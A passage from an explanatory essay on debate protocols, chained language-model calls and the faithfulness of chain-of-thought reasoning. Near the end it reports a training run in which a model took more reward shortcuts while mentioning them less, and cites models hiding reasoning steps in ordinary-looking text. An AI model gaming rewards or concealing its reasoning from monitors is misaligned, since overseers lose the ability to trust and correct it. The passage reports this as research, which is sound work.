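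In the RSA example, Bob could say that each of the million statements is 99.9998% likely to be true and that the conclusion is false. These estimates are consistent because he expects about two of the statements to be false. Alice cannot gain by challenging him because she does not know which ones are false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can always find probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth. She then gains almost nothing, on average, by lying.

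If Alice is honest and Bob lies about her main claim, either his estimates become inconsistent somewhere or the judge catches him on the final claim. The rewards more than double each round, so catching him once earns Alice more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same 99.9998% against a true argument with a million steps. Each estimate is off by so little that Alice cannot prove him wrong. She can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that such an argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability.

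One false line is enough to ruin a deductive proof. Lean's kernel can accept proofs with millions of lines because it checks every line by exact rules. Human judges can check only a few claims and sometimes get those wrong, so they need arguments that hold up despite some errors.

Elizabeth Barnes, who led the earlier experiments with Christiano, praised the theory but did not think it should much change how serious people consider the problem. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. It is harder to accept the honest arguments that look similar, and the new rules let a judge do this only when those arguments are stable. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

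*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler set of rules and calculates exactly how fragile an argument may be. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support her view, and says that 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support her view, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, and his chance of finding an error is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If she had said that only 50 papers support her view, a single error could overturn her claim, and Bob's chance of finding it might be just 2%.

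To cover other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight $t_i$, which cannot be negative. Whenever changing the answers to some set of subclaims B would reverse the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1:

$$\sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1.$$

He chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest total. That total is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*. In the first example, he gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. In the second, he gives each of the 50 papers a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If the total is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice has to defend that one in the same way.

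After d rounds, the judge checks the last claim. If Alice's original claim was false, the judge catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions are enough to catch her with 95% probability. An exhaustive check would cover $99^3$ claims, nearly a million. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

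Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if they use the human judge only as a source of answers to individual questions. Computer scientists have overcome similar limits for ordinary programs by using details of the programs' code. Li and colleagues doubt this would work here, because it would require reading the code behind human judgement.

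## Using language model calls as the steps

Ought's researchers planned to train networks to take over from the people who answered its small questions. Language models can now answer many such questions without special training, so programmers build systems in which ordinary code sets the order of the work and a model carries out each step. For the parcel, such a program might read:

```
holiday = ask("Is this date a public holiday? Yes or no.", date)
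closing = ask("When does this office close today?", notice, holiday)
if time_now < closing:
    print("Go to the post office")
else:
    print("Wait until tomorrow")
```

Each `ask` sends a question to a language model, along with the items listed after it, and stores the reply. The comparison on the third line is ordinary code and works the same way every time. Anyone can read the plan and look up the stored values of `holiday` and `closing` to check the result. But the program doesn't show how the model got "noon" from the text of the notice. The call is a primitive step only because this decomposition stops there, and the model carries out billions of multiplications without stated meanings to answer it.

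When the steps are language model calls, only the plan is exact, and the model does most of the reasoning. This differs from having a model translate a text for a solver, which then reasons by exact rules.

*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that designers who fix the plan themselves can add steps to guard against known weaknesses, such as removing irrelevant information before the question reaches the model or rechecking the answer. The drawback is that a fixed plan can't adapt to the input. The program above will request today's closing time even if the notice is about the office closing permanently.

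### How errors add up

If one mistake ruins the result, a task of 100 steps at 99% accuracy succeeds only about 37% of the time, for the same reason that an argument from a hundred slightly uncertain premises is weak. In general, if each step is right with probability p, the number of steps n that a system can complete with probability s is

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For an even chance of success, this formula gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks negligible on a test of separate questions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point, but also finds that the formula is too simple for real models, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

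By the same formula, a system needs an error rate of about 1 in 1.4 million to have an even chance of completing a million steps. A designer can look for a model that reliable, or have a less reliable one answer each question several times and compare the answers.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took the second route with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others out of the way and then move them back on top, so each additional disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Twenty disks take $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575,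 moves.

In earlier tests, reasoning models had to produce the whole list of moves at once. They usually succeeded with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

MAKER makes a separate call for every move. The prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a two-part procedure:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
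- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The model outputs one move and the resulting position, which goes into the prompt for the next call. The prompt never includes the number of earlier moves.

For each move, the program collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. To see how well this works, suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies are the same. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped series has k more wrong votes than right ones, which makes it less probable by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$. Every series that the right answer wins has such a mirror image, so the odds in its favour are

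$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k \text{ to } 1.$$

At 99% accuracy, each additional vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by 99. The table shows the effect on a task of exactly one million steps.

| Lead required | Odds that a step is right | Average votes per step | Chance of no error in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 2.04 | almost 0 |
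| 3 | about 970,000 to 1 | 3.06 | 36% |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 4.08 | 99% |

With a lead of three, the system makes about one mistake per million steps, so it will probably fail. One more vote per step makes success almost certain. Each further vote would allow a task about 99 times as long at the same reliability, so the cost per step grows slowly as tasks get longer.

Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves before choosing one. Small models without special training in reasoning did about as well on single moves as more advanced ones, and cost far less. The team chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less dependable. When its replies were short, gpt-4.1-mini made mistakes on the order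 of once in a thousand moves, so a lead of three votes was enough. With at least three votes for each move, the run took over three million calls and finished without an error.

### When the votes are not independent

The calculation assumes that one wrong reply to a question does not make a second wrong reply more likely. That was nearly true for most moves. When the team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times.

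In the full run, replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had made an early mistake and then repeatedly contradicted itself. Badly formatted replies were also a sign of faulty reasoning. MAKER therefore discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the format, and calls the model again. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Without the filter, there were many more such moves than the one or two that independent errors would have produced.

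Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. Some replies reversed the order, treating disk 14 as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. They differed on where disk 13 ended up in the list. Votes counted together only if both the move and the new position matched, so the wrong votes split between two answers and the correct answer eventually won.

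A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected that move, since it puts disk 13 on top of disk 2. When a rule can check a step, using the rule takes less computation and is safer than voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can easily solve the whole puzzle. They chose it to test whether model calls can be chained reliably, and knowing the correct answer to every step helps with that test.

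Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on a question that a model usually gets wrong. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong one wins with probability 77%, and if it needs a lead of ten, 98%. One such step in a million would ruin the task. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that this can happen even when several models vote, because they may have learned from similar data and respond to the same misleading phrase in a prompt. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, which may help if the wording caused the mistake but not if the model lacks the knowledge.

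MAKER also depended on people to decompose the problem. They defined what counted as one step and put the strategy in every prompt, so the experiment tested only the execution of steps, not their selection. In a smaller experiment, the team had model calls propose ways to split a problem in two, vote on the proposals, solve the parts and vote again on how to combine them. The system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right. This is a start, but most problems lack a standard decomposition like the one schoolchildren learn for multiplication.

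### Letting a model write the plan

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, a system in which a language model both writes the program and answers the questions in it. In one example, the task is to find which volleyball court in "the City by the Bay" has had the most games go to a tie-break. The model writes a short Python program with three kinds of step. A model call is used to identify the city as San Francisco. A new copy of DOLORES, which writes its own program, finds the city's courts. Plain code then counts the tie-breaks at each court and selects the court with the most.

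The researchers compared DOLORES with four other ways of organising model calls, on four sets of questions and with three models. DOLORES had the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations. It used 12.9 times as many tokens on average, although each thread of work was much shorter. To test whether the extra computation explained the result, the researchers ran the strongest competitor with a similar amount of computation and chose its final answer by voting. This changed its scores by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1.

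Much of the planning skill came from people. For each set of questions, the researchers invented two or three similar tasks, talked through how they would solve them, and turned their solutions into five to ten worked examples for the prompt. Without the examples, scores fell by 70% on average. On a set of questions about an invented world, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.11. Replacing the examples with written advice on how to divide a task lowered it to 0.08, which was worse than simply removing them. The model in this test, Qwen3-32B, dates from 2025 and was never among the strongest, so later models may need less help.

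### Libraries of recurring moves

People need not write the examples if a system can learn from its own successes. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reasoning Primitives from Agent Traces*, started with a common type of agent called ReAct, which alternates between writing a thought, taking an action such as a search, and reading the result. They noticed that its thoughts about different problems often repeated the same moves. In murder mysteries, for example, it kept checking alibis and comparing motives. Their method turns such moves into a small library:

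1. Run the agent on training problems and keep only the runs with correct answers.
2. Collect the thoughts and have a language model give each one a short label, such as "verify alibi consistency".
3. Merge labels that mean the same thing, and rank them by how often they occur.
4. For each of the five most frequent, show a model up to five sample thoughts and have it write a name and a description of the move.

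The agent then works on new problems with only these moves and a command to finish. It chooses each move, and a separate model call carries it out by following the move's description. These moves, such as "decide whether this suspect is the killer", are far larger than the operations in Taatgen's model.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the model DeepSeek-V3. "Direct reasoning" means the model simply reasons in writing and then answers.

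| Task | Original agent | Direct reasoning | Steps designed by people | Learned library | Gain over original agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 45 | 60 | 69 | 75 | +30 |
| Who believes an object is where | 50 | 40 | 58 | 69 | +19 |
| Assigning people to teams | 38 | 65 | 51 | 68 | +30 |
| Basketball contract rules | 30 | 48 | 73 | 74 | +44 |
| Scheduling meetings | 7 | 22 | 14 | 29 | +22 |

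The library beat the agent it came from on every task. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the agent's inconsistency. The agent works out each move afresh, sometimes well and sometimes badly, while the library defines each move once, based on several good examples. Taking the most common of 20 directly reasoned answers did not work as well, scoring 66% on the murder mysteries and 45% on the beliefs about objects.

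Some of these gains are inflated, because the original agent was a weak starting point and its scores varied from run to run. Over three runs, it averaged 54% on the murder mysteries and the library averaged 71%, a gain of 17 points instead of 30. The library cost an average of $5.23 per task, including the training runs, compared with $0.64 for the original agent, according to an October 2026 revision of the paper. On problems with long calculations, the library did worse than direct reasoning until the researchers used Python for the arithmetic.

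The revision also tests whether the descriptions matter or whether giving each move its own call is enough. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full library averaged 78.4% over the five tasks. When every description was replaced with the same vague instruction, the average fell to 67.7%. When the moves were also renamed "helper 1", "helper 2" and so on, it fell to 64.2%, below the original agent's 68.2%. The meaning of a step's name can affect a language model's output, whereas it had no effect on how MYCIN's rules ran. Editing a description can therefore change what the system does, but a person has to run the system to find out how.

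Lei and colleagues tried limiting the library to three, five and ten moves, and ten never gave the best results. On the questions about beliefs, accuracy was 72% with three moves and 52% with ten. The researchers think that a large library makes it harder for the agent to choose. *EvoReason* (2026), which applies a similar idea to product recommendation, keeps revising its library during training by examining failed attempts to see which moves are missing or do not work.

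### Nine fixed operations

A library learned from one kind of problem may not suit another. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, proposes a single vocabulary for official decisions such as insurance appeals, loan changes and permits. His system, Cognitive Core, has nine operations, each performed by a language model:

- *Retrieve* gathers evidence, *classify* puts the case in a category, and *investigate* tests hypotheses about it.
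- *Verify* checks the case against a list of rules, one at a time.
- *Deliberate* recommends a decision, and *generate* writes it up as a document.
- *Challenge* argues against the decision, and *reflect* judges whether the objection is a good reason to change it.
- *Govern* decides how much human review the case needs.

Each operation must return certain items. *Verify*, for instance, must list the rules it checked and any violations. Ordinary code can then calculate what share of the relevant rules the model covered, without relying on the model's stated confidence. The code also records every step in a log that reveals later tampering, but the log can't establish whether the recorded reasoning produced the decision.

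The order of the operations can be fixed in advance, or a model can choose it within limits. The model cannot skip *challenge* or *govern*. The code always runs *challenge* after *generate*, and if the decision survives, the code runs *govern* and stops.

Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, and compared it with two ordinary prompts, one for a ReAct agent and one that asked for a plan first. He reports 10, 6 and 5 correct decisions (91%, 55% and 45%), but his case-by-case table shows 9, 5 and 4, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ordinary prompts tended to approve treatment. In one case, both correctly found that the patient did not meet the criteria but approved the treatment anyway.

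Seck considers it more important that Cognitive Core sent both of its wrong decisions to a person before they took effect. But according to the table, it stopped seven of the 11 cases for review, and a random choice of seven would have included both errors 38% of the time. The two ordinary prompts could not send cases for review, so all their errors were bound to go unnoticed. Seck also picked the cases to expose the weaknesses his system was designed to fix, and he says that 11 are too few to support general claims about accuracy.

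He does not claim that nine operations are enough for all reasoning, but he configured the system for seven kinds of decision without needing a tenth. This is some evidence that the list is useful. It is weaker evidence that these are the natural parts of reasoning, because broad operations such as *investigate* and *deliberate* can cover almost anything the others leave out.

### How small a step should be

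MAKER's steps were as small as possible, and Meyerson and colleagues show that larger ones would have been prohibitively expensive for that task. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each move right 99% of the time, only about 1 call in 23,000 would get them all right. Running the program would mean paying for an enormous number of replies before enough of them matched.

The Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to small steps because continuing requires only the previous move and the positions of 20 disks. Few tasks can be summed up so briefly, and a model call that is given too little information can go wrong, as Ought's participants did with the film reviews.

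Even when no information is lost, dividing a step improves accuracy only if the parts are reliable enough. If two calls replace one that is right 90% of the time, and both have to be right, each must be right more than 95% of the time, since $0.95^2$ is about 0.90. If mistakes can also occur in passing the result from one call to the other, each call must be even more reliable.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the effect of step size in mathematics. A strong model, GPT-5.4, divided problems into intermediate goals for a much smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, first in a version with a few large steps and then in one with steps about four times finer. The researchers compared the two versions on 33 families of problems. Under each of two test conditions, the outcome was the same for 28 families, and the total number solved differed by only one. The smaller model succeeded in 17% to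 20% of its attempts with either step size, so the finer steps did not help it much.

Larger steps can even improve performance. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd, 2024) reviews earlier work in which combining several tasks in one prompt improved performance on all of them. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which divides decisions about sales tax among different numbers of model calls, hypothesizes that an intermediate number will be the most accurate. A call that covers too many tasks may mix up its instructions, while very narrow calls may lose context and introduce errors when results pass between them.

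Models also differ in how they divide the same task. Lei and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each build a library for scheduling meetings. DeepSeek-V3 produced five moves, including one to look up travel times and one to check constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a single move, "generate meeting schedule", and the agent that used it got 83% of the schedules right.

The best step size may depend on the model, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) suggests. Lei and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the murder, belief and team problems, averaged over three runs, the learned library beat direct reasoning by 14 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3 but by only 7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already better at all three without the library. After designers carefully divide a task for one model, its successor may do nearly as well with the whole task in one call.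 The designers would then have to decide whether to keep the plan just because it is readable.

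## Testing whether written reasoning produces the answer

When a model does a whole task in one call, people can read only the steps it writes before its answer. In the post office example, it might write that today is a public holiday, that the office closes at noon on public holidays and that it is now two o'clock. It might add "wait, let me check the date again" before answering that the person should stay at home. This *written reasoning*, often called a chain of thought, looks much like the numbered list in that example.

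A resolution prover derives each new line from earlier ones by a rule, so it cannot reach the empty clause without the lines above it. But a language model's answer may not depend on the steps it writes. The model computes every word from the question and all the text so far, so it could work out "closed" directly from the question and write the steps anyway. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated steps produced the answer. Steps can be correct but unfaithful, or full of mistakes but faithful because those mistakes led to the answer.

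Written reasoning can be unfaithful because it includes steps that didn't affect the answer or leaves out something that did. Researchers test for the first problem by changing the written reasoning and for the second by changing the question.

### Deleting and corrupting steps

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried several such changes on Claude models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes some of them:

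- Ask for the answer before the model has written any reasoning. If the answer is the same, the model may not have needed the text.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the content of the text was unnecessary.

They also inserted mistakes. How much the text affected the answer varied greatly between tasks.

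Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, extended the test of inserting mistakes. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps and changed one step. In arithmetic problems, they altered a number or swapped plus for minus. In other problems, they might confidently assert a wrong answer or rule out the right one. They then deleted everything after the changed step and had the model continue from there. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B, in percent.

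| Type of question | Usual accuracy | Ignored the change | Openly corrected it | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The model nearly always got the right answer on easy arithmetic, whatever the altered step contained, but it went wrong ten times as often on hard questions. The type of change does not explain the difference. When Jia and Mu used verbal changes on the school arithmetic, 6.5% of the continuations went wrong, compared with 64.5% when they changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems.

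The two middle columns are much less certain than the last. A language model sorted the cases, and the share of correct continuations it classed as ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of its instructions. Counting wrong answers avoids that problem, but the planted mistake did not cause all of them. In one group of hard-reasoning cases that ended in a wrong answer, two human annotators judged that the tested model had ignored the change 40% of the time. The tested models were also small, and one trained specifically for reasoning followed planted mistakes less often.

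If the answer follows a mistake planted in the written reasoning, the model uses that text. Jia and Mu point out that this does not show that the text describes the network's internal computation. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or may have used it and corrected the mistake.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, give every step a score. They stop the model right after the step, prompt it for a final result, and record the probability p of the answer it originally gave. Then they slightly alter the numbers in the step and record the new probability p′. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

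$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|p_{\text{intact}} - p'_{\text{intact}}| + |p_{\text{altered}} - p'_{\text{altered}}|\,\right).$$

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, because the model can recover the step's result from them. When the earlier steps are altered too, altering this step lowers the probability from 50% to 10%. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.40, which is 0.21, so the step matters even though the model could have reached the answer without it.

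Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of the decorative steps looked like careful checks of earlier work.

"Decorative" may be too harsh for some steps. The score measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately, so a step that sets up an equation may score low even if all the later steps depend on it. A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, but is still worth making. However, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely reduced accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps reduced it quickly, so much of the text was unnecessary given the rest.

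Models also tend to settle on an answer early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. That probability often jumped to a high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stayed there. Stopping at the jump shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

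### Planting a hint

Deleting steps from the written reasoning cannot reveal a cause that the reasoning never mentions. To test for such causes, researchers introduce one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

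In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Acknowledgment rates in those cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who reads only the answer would usually not see the hint mentioned.

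These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are graded. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three graders on the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search, then had a panel of three language models judge the cases that the patterns missed. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The table shows the percentage of cases that each grader counted as faithful, for four of the tested models and overall.

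| Model | Word patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

A model might write that the professor prefers B, then argue for B on other grounds. The word patterns count this as an acknowledgement, but a grader looking for the real reason may not. For hints about what someone else thinks, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% with the panel and 53.9% with Claude. The rankings also differ, with Qwen3.5-27B first with the panel and seventh with Claude. Published rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, including the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1.

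A model that passes has acknowledged one particular influence but may not acknowledge others. By Claude's grading, the models acknowledged hints that suggested something unethical 79.4% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5%. In another experiment that Young cites, which used logical puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Comparing the text with the shortest proof

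A step can affect the answer even if a shorter solution would leave it out. In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) measured how many steps in models' solutions to school mathematics problems were necessary. They generated the problems from logical facts and rules so that a program could find the shortest proof of each answer, then added irrelevant facts. They matched the sentences in a model's solution to statements the program could derive and counted how many of those statements the shortest proof needed.

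Suppose Ryan has three cats and gets two more, and has four dogs and gives one away. Finding how many cats he has takes one addition. A solution that also calculates the number of dogs contains two valid steps, one of them irrelevant. When about half the facts in a problem were irrelevant, about half the models' steps were too, even in solutions that reached the correct answer. The models took more irrelevant steps when the irrelevant facts shared words with the question, such as "Ryan" or "cats".

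This is again the problem of selecting which conclusions to draw. OSCAR avoided useless ones by working backwards from the question, whereas the language models seem to have relied partly on shared words as a rule of thumb. Even a perfect score would not show that the written reasoning produced the answer, because a model could reach the answer some other way and then write out the shortest proof.

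The same limit applies to studies that only describe the text. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled 192,000 pieces of written reasoning for 28 elements, such as decomposition, verification and backtracking. The labels show what kinds of steps models write, but not whether those steps affect the answer. Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence that they do: prompting models to follow sequences of elements common in successful solutions raised performance on complex problems by up to 66.7%.

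### The case against calling it reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University thinks researchers should stop calling this text reasoning. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, they accept that models perform better when they write text first, but deny that this gives users any reason to read the text as an account of how the model found its answer.

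To test whether written reasoning produces the answer, researchers trained neural networks on mazes, each paired with a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. Because A\* follows exact rules, a program could check every line of the records the networks later wrote. The networks often found a correct path after writing an invalid record, and a valid record did not guarantee a correct path.

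The researchers then trained other networks on records they had swapped between mazes, so each record described the wrong maze. These networks did about as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the text matters more than its meaning. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved the networks' accuracy but did not necessarily make their records more valid.

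The length of the text was also misleading. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records for mazes with no walls, which A\* solves almost immediately. The group also found that showing people a model's reasoning made them more likely to accept its wrong answers.

The maze experiments show that a network can learn to give good answers after meaningless text. But nothing in a swapped record could have helped the network solve its maze, so training was likely to produce a network that ignored the content. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a large model that has learned from human explanations, because the text that model writes might help it.

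Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he describes a model that solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026 as "reasoning like a human would", and invites people to read its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw chains of thought private, so outsiders cannot run deletion tests on the strongest models.

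### When a task is too long to do without the text

Models seem to rely more on their written reasoning when a task requires it. Jia and Mu's results fit this pattern, and two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't perform well without it.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Language models are mostly *transformers*, networks that pass their numbers through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of five cups, and the model must say where it is after a long list of swaps. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same. If a widely accepted assumption in complexity theory is true,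 no fixed transformer can answer correctly for every length of list without writing out intermediate steps first.

If the transformer can write before answering, it can write down which cup hides the ball after each swap. Each new word then depends only on the previous word and the next swap. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved more generally that an idealised transformer that writes a polynomial number of words before answering can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Without this intermediate writing, it can solve only a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

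The text plays the same role as the note that Turing's forgetful calculator leaves before going away. A transformer can carry a calculation through more successive stages than it has layers only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked about as well as readable reasoning. Extra dots let the network do more calculations in parallel, but they cannot pass the ball's position from one step to the next, because a dot is the same whichever cup hides the ball.

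The theorem does not guarantee that people can read the results. The network could write "apple" for the first cup and "Tuesday" for the second, and the calculation would work just as well. Young mentions an experiment in which models learned to hide reasoning steps in ordinary-looking text. The theorem also describes what a transformer could do with suitable parameters, but training may not find them.

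### Rewarding each step

Training affects whether the text is correct and whether it is faithful. DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from *outcome rewards*. It wrote many solutions to problems with known answers, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful texts more likely. Because the program checked only the final answer, a solution gets the full reward if two mistakes cancel out and no reward if its only mistake is a slip in the last line.

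*Process rewards* score each step separately. People mark the steps of sample solutions as right or wrong, and a second network learns to predict their marks. Its scores can guide training or help choose among several solutions. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that, in mathematics, supervising steps worked better than supervising final answers. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the method has received less attention since DeepSeek-R1 succeeded without it.

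Process rewards help a reader check an argument line by line, but the network that assigns them scores only the text. A model can therefore be rewarded for good written steps even if a different calculation produces its answer. Having the model translate the question into a program for a solver is safer because the program then determines the answer, but this works only for questions that the model can translate.

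Rewards can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes such a case. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed how a model took shortcuts in a small training run where the grader could see that reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work. The training run did not contribute to any released model.

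Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61%. Anyone who judged the model by its text would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

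In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence, though from only one pair of runs, that training on the text made the model mention shortcuts less often. The text was still somewhat useful for monitoring, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts even at the end.

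Developers could instead reward faithfulness, as *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes. A researcher changes the factor that the model's written reasoning presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model writes that the office is closed because of the holiday, the researcher changes the date to an ordinary Tuesday and asks again. Training would favour reasoning that correctly predicts the new answer. A model trained this way should do well on the test, but its score would be weaker evidence of faithfulness about factors that the training never varied.

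## Replacing a trained network with a readable program

Even faithful written reasoning leaves out the computation that takes place among the network's internal numbers, and newer models can do more without writing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

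Some researchers try to work out which steps a trained network performs and write those steps down as a program. Others want to write the program directly and train as little as possible. Either approach would produce a program that people could read, run and correct.

### Addition on a clock

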